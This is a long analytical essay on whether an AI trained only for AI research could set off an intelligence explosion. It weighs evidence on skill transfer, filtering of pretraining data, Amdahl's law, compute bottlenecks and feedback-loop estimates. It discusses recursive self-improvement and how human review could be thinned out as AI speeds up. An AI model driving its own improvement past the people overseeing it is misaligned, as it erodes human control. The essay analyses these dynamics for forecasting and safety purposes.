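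We can't tell from one case how often outside knowledge is necessary. A second route to an idea is also much easier to find after someone has reached it. Bengio and colleagues had most of the pieces in 2013 but did not arrive at the modern method. Still, the case does show that when a breakthrough comes from another field, this is weak evidence that it could only have come from there.

### What AI researchers expect

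AI researchers disagree about where their work is heading. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and five came from other technology companies and nonprofits.

Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. One scientist at a leading company thought that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" and would need only a little more work to become superhuman at it. On this view, such a model has little left to learn about research taste.

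The evidence since then counts against that view. Participants in four of the interviews proposed tracking progress by the length of tasks AI can complete, from the one- or two-hour software tasks then possible to research projects of 40 hours or more. Little more than a year later, METR found that models could complete tasks about a working week long but could not design an evaluation that its staff wanted to use. So far, models have become much better at long programming tasks than at choosing what to do. The gap could still close quickly, given how much the models improved at evaluation design within a year.

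The researchers disagreed mainly about what happens after AI can do research by itself. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers can see unreleased systems and know what the work involves, but they also have reasons to believe in what they are building. The interviews can't show how much each of these influences explains the difference.

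The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 14% agreed to take part. They found many through papers and workshops on self-improving AI and related subjects, and others through personal recommendations, though they did ask for people who might disagree. Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share may well be lower in the field as a whole.

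Field and colleagues borrowed the term ASARA from Eth and Davidson but gave their participants a looser definition, which covers any system that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. A very good programming assistant with no research taste would qualify. When participants agreed that such systems are coming, they were not necessarily predicting a system that can choose its own research questions, let alone one that can do so while knowing little about anything outside AI research.

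## Can a specialist researcher be trained without making it general?

Even if good AI research doesn't require knowledge of law or medicine, a specialist researcher might be impossible to train in practice, because the only known way of producing research skill might also produce general ability. Training for rowing makes a rower faster on a bicycle too, because it strengthens the heart and legs, which both sports use. Training an AI system to do research might likewise make it a passable lawyer.

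The claim that generality is a by-product of training is about today's methods, so it may not hold for new ones. It could also be true of some kinds of generality and not others. For example, training might improve a system's reasoning in every field but teach it little about most of them.

### The argument from the researcher's job

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defend a strong version of the by-product claim in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from April 2025. They reject the common expectation that AI will automate science first and everything else afterwards. Their reasoning has four steps:

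1. Most of a researcher's work is not abstract reasoning, by which they mean work with language, logic or mathematics alone, such as coding or proving a theorem.
2. The rest of the work takes agency (carrying a long project through, which includes operating software and coordinating with colleagues), multimodality (handling images and other material as well as text) and coherence over long contexts (keeping track of everything relevant in a long piece of work).
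3. A system with all these abilities could also do most other jobs, many of which demand less.
4. So by the time AI can do the whole of a researcher's job, it will probably have taken over a large share of ordinary work already.

For the first step, they reviewed an official US list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform. They judged that six need only abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. They also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, label the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it labeled much of that work as needing physical presence or advanced computer use.

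Medical science is a poor guide to machine learning. Several of the tasks that failed the test involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or operating laboratory equipment, none of which AI researchers do. Multimodality matters less in AI research, where most of the material is code and logs. Agency and coherence still matter a great deal, because an agent that runs experiments for a week has to remember what it has tried and notice when its plan has stopped making sense.

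For AI research, then, the argument depends mostly on the third step, which assumes that agency carries over between fields. Some of it surely does, since an agent that keeps good notes and recovers from its own errors would be better at both experiments and bookkeeping. But a bookkeeper also has to know which expenses the tax office will accept and when a client's explanation sounds wrong, and an agent wouldn't learn either of these from a year of training runs.

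Critics of the essay gave several reasons why AI research might still be automated early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so companies would use expensive automated workers in AI research first. The field is lightly regulated, and AI companies understand the work and have records of their own past projects to train on. Mistakes also matter less in research, because a few excellent ideas make up for many bad ones, while a surgeon has to be reliable every time. Exceptional reasoning may also be a bigger advantage in research than in most jobs.

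High salaries and light regulation only affect where companies would use a capable system. A system that could also do accounting would still be general, even if its owner used it only to run experiments. The companies' records, the tolerance for mistakes and the value of exceptional reasoning are better objections, because they may explain how a system could become good enough for AI research while it was still too ignorant or unreliable for other work.

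In a reply to readers, a co-author restated the essay's thesis in economic terms, saying that automating research alone would raise output much less than automating labour in general. He added that technological progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and the work of people outside research. This defends the essay's main claim, about where the economic value of AI will come from, but it doesn't strengthen the claim about abilities. A system could add little to the economy directly and still start an intelligence explosion.

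Events since 2025 fit poorly with the predicted order, although the essay is about full automation, which has not happened anywhere. Anthropic reports that AI already does about a quarter of the company's research under only high-level supervision, but the systems doing it are general models, as one would expect from the by-product claim.

### Broad progress or a narrow ascent

Nathan Lambert, who works on training open language models, doubts that AI research will produce a narrow superhuman system. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he points out that the systems furthest ahead of people, such as the Go program AlphaGo, trained in environments that contained only one domain. He sees no sign that language models are on a similar path. They are becoming reliable at many tasks they used to complete only a few percent of the time, rather than pulling far ahead of people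 in one field.

Lambert thinks AI research is too open-ended for an AI to master it the way AlphaGo mastered Go. A computer can easily check whether a model's prediction error has fallen, but he did not think measures like this were limiting progress when he wrote. Much of the work is exploring data and building intuitions. When he and his colleagues trained Tülu 3, a family of open models, a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the models' mathematics. He calls this a lucky find and says a search for a higher score could not have led to it.

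A commenter who expects a rapid explosion replied under the essay that the argument for one depends on systems beating people at the whole job of AI research, including the messy work with data, and not on that research being a closed game. Developers could reward a model whenever its idea improves a small training run, train it to forecast experimental results, or hope that skill at checkable tasks generalizes. The commenter guessed that unassisted people with a fixed amount of compute would need 3 to 10 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Lambert answered that gains in the areas where models are improving do not necessarily bring scientific reasoning or intuition. The commenter agreed that this might be the main point on which they differed.

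Later results support the commenter on one point. Wen and colleagues' predictor of research results is an early success for the forecasting proposal, and the rapid gains in Anthropic's code-speed exercise seem to resemble AlphaGo's rise more than any result available to Lambert in early 2025 did. But the exercise covers only one checkable part of a researcher's job, and the model that did so well at it is general-purpose.

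Lambert also makes an observation that counts against the by-product claim. He writes that AI researchers improve models in the fields they focus on, seldom by accident, and that companies pay for training data that closely resembles popular benchmarks. If today's models are broad mainly because developers worked on many fields separately, a developer who worked only on AI research might get a model that is good at that and not much else.

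### A general factor in benchmark scores

Scores on AI benchmarks seem to suggest that a specialist can't be trained without making it general, because models that do well in one field usually do well in others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people in 1904 and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. Researchers often measure the pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variance, a measure of how much the test-takers differ. This sum, called the first principal component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people.

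Studies of language models often find a higher share. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) attributes 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests and 591 models to the general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90%, though from only 19 models and five benchmarks. Their methods differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on different benchmarks. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields.

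This is partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. But when Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the first component still accounted for 77%.

Shared effort could be. Suppose a model's score in each field is its developer's total effort plus an independent part, and that training in one field does nothing for any other. If effort varies between developers three times as much as the independent part (measured by variance), the scores in any two fields have a correlation of 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. When all the correlations among k tests equal c, the first component accounts for

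(1 + (k − 1) × c) ÷ k

of the variance. With five tests and a correlation of 0.75, that is 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a general factor as strong as the one in the data can appear without any transfer at all.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes a "deep" world, where a single ability governs performance on everything, from a "contingent" one, where developers have to work on each ability separately and do so because customers want them all. In its data, the first component accounts for about half the variance. A weaker second component, on which Anthropic's Claude models score highest, is associated with being good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The essay treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional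 at mathematics.

The evidence has since become a little weaker. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) still finds Claude models better at software engineering than their general level suggests. But the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of that level, a smaller gap than for earlier models. Either Anthropic trained these models harder on mathematics or their other skills began to carry over to it, and we can't tell which from the scores.

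Even the number of factors is in doubt. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early study of 29 models that found three factors, the largest closely related to model size. Krakauer suggests that the general factor may be breaking up, because its share falls from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. But the later group has only four models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changes in the models under study and to sets of benchmarks that cover too little.

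This evidence also comes mostly from models that developers wanted to be broad. Skills may go together in those models without a specialist needing all of them. A better test of the by-product claim is to train a model in one field and measure its ability in others.

### What training on mathematics does to other skills

For *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating worked solutions from a larger model. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

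| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Healthcare questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

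The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved by 11 points in programming and 15 in science without practising either, which is good evidence for the by-product claim. It gained much less on the healthcare questions, perhaps because they depend more on knowledge. The large gain in planning is hard to interpret because the low starting score of 10.7% may reflect simple failures, such as not giving the answer in the expected form.

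Imitation improved the model's mathematics almost as much, but made it much worse at following instructions and answering questions in conversation. When Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 existing open models, most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields, and the training method was the best predictor of which ones had. So a developer can narrow a model's skills unintentionally. But this kind of damage would not produce a useful specialist, because a research agent needs to follow instructions.

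Some later studies also find strong transfer. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics, with almost no programming in the training data, raised a model's score on a programming benchmark by 24.4 points from 58.5%. Training on ordinary chat raised it by 23.8 points. On a mathematics benchmark, the researchers traced the gains to fewer reasoning errors, not to tidier answers. One explanation for the similar programming gains is that the model could already program better than it usually did, and that almost any kind of training brought out this ability.

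Other studies find that transfer depends on which field a model trains on and which it is tested on. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small model improved at mathematics after training on any of four fields, but improved at logic and puzzles mainly after training on those. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), small models learned to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics also made them better at picking between programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. An AI specialized in AI research would practise mainly on code, which transferred less than mathematics in the second study.

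The starting model matters too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen and Google's Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Their Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions, while Qwen had only been pretrained, so Qwen may simply have had more unused ability to bring out.

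Cheng and colleagues explain these results by treating a model as choosing a strategy for each problem and then carrying it out. In their idealized account, training on mathematics removes strategies that earn no reward and keeps the relative frequencies of the rest. Suppose a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that A and B earn equal reward while C earns none. Training removes C, and B rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5%. Suppose the model then chooses strategies the same way on a problem from another field and carries them out correctly. Its success rate rises from 30% to 37.5% if only B works on that problem, and falls from 20% to zero if only C works.

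They then compared the solutions Qwen produced before and after training. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. So training mostly shifted the model toward strategies it already used, though some of the strategies in that 13% may have been new to it or too rare to show up in 16 attempts.

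In this picture, a model's breadth comes mostly from pretraining, and reinforcement learning changes how much of that breadth appears in its behavior. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) draws a similar conclusion. It finds strong transfer between mathematics, code and science, which pretraining text covers heavily, and minimal transfer for abstract logic, which it covers thinly. The experiments by Huan and Cheng used models with 12 to 14 billion weights, and larger models trained for much longer could behave differently. If this picture is right, a developer who wants a narrow system has to start by restricting the pretraining text.

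### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this as a safety measure in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text related to biological weapons from the training material, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They observed no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. Teaching the models the missing material afterwards was hard, even with up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

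Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, removed a much more ordinary subject, medicine, from the training data. They filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less harm to other abilities for the same loss of medical ability. The method worked better on larger models. Their largest models did about as well on medical text as models trained normally with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

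So a model can be trained to know little medicine without becoming worse at other things, but it may still be able to learn medicine. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information into the prompt, their filtered models could still use it. A specialist model with access to a search engine could fill many of its gaps as it worked, and research agents usually need that access to find papers.

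Leaving out one subject is also very different from leaving out nearly all of them. A model trained without medical text can still learn how to weigh evidence from history books, how to follow rules from legal texts, and how to explain itself from millions of ordinary conversations. Nobody knows how much of this other text a developer could remove before the model became a worse researcher. Machine-learning papers are in English, and understanding them takes a lot of common knowledge. For example, a paper on a model that summarizes news makes little sense to a reader who doesn't know what news is for.

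Removing most subjects from the training data would also make the shortage of training text much worse, and artificial data could probably make up only part of the difference. The company would then have little to sell. Erdil and Barnett expect AI that handles ordinary office tasks to be more profitable for the foreseeable future than AI that is good only at research, which gives companies a reason to train for breadth even if research does not require it.

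### Which kinds of narrowness look achievable

It seems possible to keep a model's knowledge narrow, at least by removing subjects that the developer can identify. The filtering experiments directly support this, though they used fairly small models.

It seems possible to train an AI researcher whose skills are relatively narrow. Reinforcement learning in one field often improves performance in others, but unevenly and sometimes not at all, so very heavy training on AI research could put a system far ahead of people in that field while leaving it mediocre at law. It would probably be weakest at work that depends on specialist facts, dealing with people, or standards that nobody can score. It would probably have some ability at any task that requires careful reasoning from a text, because it would need the same skill to read papers and interpret results.

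The hardest kind of specialization to achieve would be an inability to learn other work quickly. None of these experiments produced a model that reasoned excellently in one field but couldn't learn another from written material. The definition of general intelligence includes quick learning, so a specialist trained with today's methods might count as general after a few days with the right textbooks, even if it knew no law at first.

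Researchers could test this by extending the comparison suggested earlier for research taste, between a model pretrained only on technical text and one pretrained on the usual mixture. Once both models were equally good at research, they would study the same law textbook and take the same exam. If the narrow model did much worse, training for research would not have been enough to make it learn other subjects quickly.

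## How the work a specialist cannot do limits the feedback loop

Suppose a developer does train a specialist researcher, and it turns out to be superb at most of AI research but useless at the rest. The rest would take as long as before and would soon account for most of the time. If the specialist does a share s of the work k times as fast as people did, and nobody speeds up the remainder, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

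1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a project that used to take people 100 days and a specialist that works 30 times as fast.

| Share the specialist can do | Days for its share | Days for the rest | Speed-up | Speed-up if its share took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 50 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 10 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.3 | 1 | 23 | 100 |

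Suppose a research project takes 100 days without AI, and a specialist AI does its share of the work 30 times faster. If it takes over half the work, the pace almost doubles. Raising its share from 90% to 99% triples the pace. At 90%, the project takes 13 days, and making the specialist even faster could save at most three of them, because the other ten are spent on work it can't do.

A specialist's ignorance of a field does little to slow a project if that field takes up little of the project's time. An hour of legal advice, for example, would barely slow a 100-day project. Waiting for experiments is a more serious limit. If it takes up 30% of a project's time, no amount of skill elsewhere can make the project more than 3.3 times as fast unless somebody also shortens the experiments.

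The formula assumes that no task can substitute for another, so no amount of extra coding helps while the team is waiting for someone to choose the next experiment.

### When tasks can partly replace each other

Real research is more flexible than that. A team short of good ideas can test more mediocre ones, and a team with few chips can think harder before each run. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use about σ% more compute per researcher.

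At σ = 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and a surplus of one is useless. Between 0 and 1, more of one input raises output, but only up to a ceiling set by the amount of the other. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling.

Tadepalli applies this idea to the tasks within AI research. In his model, unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks could speed up research by at most a factor of (1 − s)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ)). The table shows this limit for three values of σ.

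| Share of work automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

The column for σ = 0 repeats the last column of the previous table. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which comes from a model of the whole economy, and he allows for values from 0 to 0.83. So if a tenth of the work were always beyond a specialist, that might limit the speed-up to 10 times or to several hundred times, depending on σ. Nobody has measured σ for the tasks a specialist couldn't do.

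In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but an intelligence explosion can still happen if the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking fast enough. Under his central estimates, AI automates about 60% of the remaining work each time the length of the tasks it can complete doubles. In 80% of his simulations, the efficiency of AI labour limited progress more than the unautomated tasks did.

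But his figures come from general models, and a specialist might have gaps that never shrink. Steady growth in the length of tasks that models can complete would not rule this out, because the tasks a specialist cannot do may be short. Judging whether a chatbot's answer would help a worried parent, for example, takes about a minute.

### Research labour and compute

Even a specialist that could do every research task would need chips to test its ideas, a need that Tadepalli's model leaves out. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include it through a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs:

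F = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

F is effective research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). σ determines what happens to F if AI makes research labour far more abundant while the number of chips stays the same.

The next table shows how much faster research would go, starting from today's inputs and weighting compute and labour equally. The ceilings come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an institute in Oxford. The other columns follow from the same formula.

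| σ | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 316 | None |

One estimate of σ for American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research resembled manufacturing, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed it up only about sixfold. Estimates from across the economy imply maximum speedups of about 2 to 100 times.

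Forethought gives several reasons for not applying these estimates to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganize to use whatever is plentiful, and AI researchers might reorganize within days. The note's informed guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, partly because its author had discussed with AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour, and a ceiling below 30 seemed too low.

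The elasticity also changes the condition for an explosion. The earlier rule, that progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, holds when σ is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 ÷ (1 − γ). When σ is below 1, research effort eventually hits its ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that progress speeds up without more effort. If that were true, a fixed number of human researchers could also have started an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

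### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the price of compute relative to wages with each company's research compute per employee. Their main model gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily stand in for compute. A second model gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour can't stand in for compute at all.

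The first model uses raw compute, while the second uses the number of experiments close in size to the largest AI models, calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used for training.

A hypothetical example shows why this reverses the answer. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, the largest models need 30 times as much of it, and wages double. Relative to a researcher's wage, a unit of compute is now 20 times cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment costs 1.5 times as much. Suppose the company also spends a larger share of its budget on compute than before. If we measure the input in units of compute, spending has shifted towards the input that got cheaper, which happens when inputs are easy to substitute for each other. If we measure it in near-frontier experiments, spending has shifted towards the input that got more expensive, which happens when they are hard to substitute.

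The data are too limited to choose between the models. There are only 27 observations, and many of the wages are estimated from job postings and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, especially the second.

Efficiency gains make the choice between the models more important. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Labour and experiments then grow together, and the threshold for r goes back to 1 whatever the value of σ. But if only near-frontier experiments are informative, better algorithms don't help, because developers also use them to make the largest models more capable. So the dispute over compute is mostly about how much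 researchers can learn from small models.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue for settling such questions by experiment and show how much depends on this question. They estimate that compute takes about two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. If σ is 1, r then has to be above 3 for an intelligence explosion, and all their central estimates of r are below that.

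Some researchers propose giving groups of AI researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They would also test methods at a range of model sizes, to see how often a gain in a small model carries over to a large one, and measure how much of past progress came from better data. They call experiments the best next step but doubt that the results will settle the matter, since few organizations have the budget for a test at the largest scale.

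One reader of the essay would rather study the research tasks and the obstacles to automating them. I think that would be more useful for judging how far a narrow researcher can replace a broad one, because randomly assigning compute budgets would only show how far labour can replace chips.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether today's feedback could keep AI progress accelerating by itself. In their model, this requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

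- the returns to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year;
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point of AI ability;
- the points of ability gained from better algorithms, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

Ability is measured here on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Each extra point has to make research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

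The real figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was little sign that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which makes the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high and note that labour is only one input to research, so the true value may be lower still.

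They also warn that the value is probably rising, which an average over 16 points can hide. If the second of the two doublings came in the last four points, the recent gain would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that feedback has been too weak on average since early 2025, but poor evidence about the next model.

A specialist's ignorance of medicine or law would weaken the loop only if AI research needed that knowledge, but the specialist could still get stuck if it improved only some kinds of algorithm. Suppose the cost of training has two equal parts and AI can reduce only one of them. Making that part ten times cheaper saves 45% of the total, and making it free saves only 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve dominate. They would expect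 the largest gains where results are easy to verify, such as making models cheaper to run, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of network.

A related condition comes from Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. With one symbol changed to avoid confusion with σ, the loop amplifies small improvements if

R = χ × a ÷ h > 1.

In the formula R = aχ/h, a is how much a gain in AI research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and h is how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose a is 3 and h is 2. If the full benefit reaches the next system, χ is 1 and R is 1.5, so gains amplify each other. If only 60% reaches it, χ is 0.6 and R is 0.9, so gains fade.

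A specialist's weaknesses would lower χ. It might develop excellent training methods but then have to wait weeks for someone to judge whether the resulting model is safe to release, or its methods might fail because it misunderstood what the model was for. People can stay in the loop without lowering χ much if they assess the results and pass them on efficiently.

In Burtsev's basic model, more chips or staff speed up progress but don't change R, so rapid progress alone isn't evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A self-amplifying loop can also be slow. If R is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, its effect takes about 1.9 years to double, even if research within each cycle is extremely fast.

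R also falls as a method approaches its limits. In Burtsev's illustration, h starts at 2 and rises towards infinity as the room for improvement runs out. If a stays at 3 and no benefit is lost, R drops below 1 a third of the way to the limit. A new kind of algorithm could move the limit, so how long the explosion lasts depends heavily on how well a specialist can find such algorithms.

### Chips and factories

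A specialist also lacks physical competence. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI: better software, better chip technology, and more chips. The software loop has the shortest delays, since it only has to wait for new models to train. Chip production has the longest, because it involves building factories, and AI will probably take it over last.

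A specialist researcher could run only the software loop on its own. It might help with chip technology where a simulator can score a design, as AlphaEvolve already does at Google. But someone who knows electronics would have to handle what the simulator leaves out, and even a perfect design makes no difference to AI research until a factory makes the chips. A specialist could improve the factory's software but could not install a machine or work out why a batch of wafers is faulty.

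Forethought points out that if improvements in software alone are too weak to drive an explosion, improvements in software and chip technology together might still be enough. A general system could pursue both more easily than a specialist could. An explosion driven only by specialists depends on how far software can advance using existing chips.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates this case by holding the compute for experiments constant while AI does all the research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports a March 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind this work. He thought three years of AI progress in one year was the most likely result, and that ten years of progress was possible. If effective compute normally grows about tenfold a year, three years of progress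 would multiply it by 1,000 and ten years by 10 billion.

The research note on compute bottlenecks defines a software explosion as a gain of at least 100,000 times in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. This is a demanding definition, equivalent to about five years of progress at the tenfold annual rate. Forethought tentatively puts the chance of this at 10–40%, allowing for compute bottlenecks. It expects these bottlenecks to matter little early on, when AI multiplies research labour by 10 to 1,000, and much more from about 100,000 onwards. The table only partly supports this view. With 1,000 times the labour, research goes 32 times as fast if σ is 1 but only 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83, which is already a large difference.

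Evidence also suggests that past software progress depended on growing hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis by Gundlach and colleagues in which pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, if A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, a model's ability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Nobody claims that real progress is this rigid, but a milder version would be another reason to lower the estimates of r for a period of fixed compute.

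Research at the University of Chicago suggests the same conclusion. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and confirm.

### Ways round the bottlenecks

The most direct way around a shortage of compute is to run smaller experiments. Forethought argues that a shortage of near-frontier experiments can't have been a decisive bottleneck in the past. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments of nearly that size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an extreme bottleneck, but weaker evidence that tiny experiments would be enough, since a leading company could raise its own spending and still afford a fair number of large runs. Some results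 from small experiments also fail to carry over to larger models.

Choosing better experiments would help even if their size stayed the same. In the earlier example, a predictor that was right about 64% of the time made one experiment as informative as about four random ones. In the production function, quadrupling the value of every experiment also quadruples the ceiling, so the sixfold ceiling from manufacturing rises to about 23-fold. Designing cleaner experiments and stopping hopeless ones early would raise it further. But each of these gains happens only once unless the specialist's judgement keeps improving, and if research taste needs broad knowledge, a specialist would be worse at this than a general system of equal technical skill.

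Some improvements need few large experiments. Better training data or better programs around an existing model may be enough to make it more capable. Forethought argues that developers need only one such route to work, so a compute bottleneck would stop them only if it blocked every route. This argument is strongest for a specialist when results can be checked, because the specialist could then try many changes without waiting for someone with wider knowledge to judge them.

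The company that owns the specialist can also hire people or pay for general AI systems built elsewhere to do the work the specialist can't. If the specialist does 90% of the work in the 100-day project and the company hires enough help to do the remaining 10% twice as fast, the project goes 12.5 times as fast instead of 7.7. Extra help speeds up tasks that more people can share, such as checking data or answering legal questions, but it does little for a decision that has to wait for one large training run to finish.

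Money can also ease the physical bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and the chips make the AI better still. A specialist brings in little revenue directly, so this loop depends on customers wanting the models it builds. The loop is also slower than the software loop, because the company has to wait for the chips. If the company uses general AI systems for the work the specialist cannot do, the specialist may still do most of the research, but the self-improving system as a whole is no longer narrow.

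## What happens when people do the rest of the work

A specialized AI system that works alongside people does not have to be good at everything AI research requires. It can do a limited range of research tasks well while people supply the goals, the judgement and the access to the physical world. AI companies already operate roughly like this, so there is evidence about how well this works, though only with general models.

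The faster AI does its share of the research, the more often people have to make decisions. Suppose a research director oversees ten projects, and each needs a decision from her every ten working days, so she makes one decision a day. If AI does everything between those decisions 30 times as fast, she has to make 30 a day, or one every 16 minutes in an eight-hour day. She can let the projects wait, hand some of the decisions to the AI, or approve plans she has barely read. If she hands over enough of them, the AI will need the judgement she was there to supply.

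### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in his own name in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes two ways a technology can improve itself. In weak recursion, the technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the materials for further railways. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball considers weak recursion the historical norm and thinks strong recursion has never happened.

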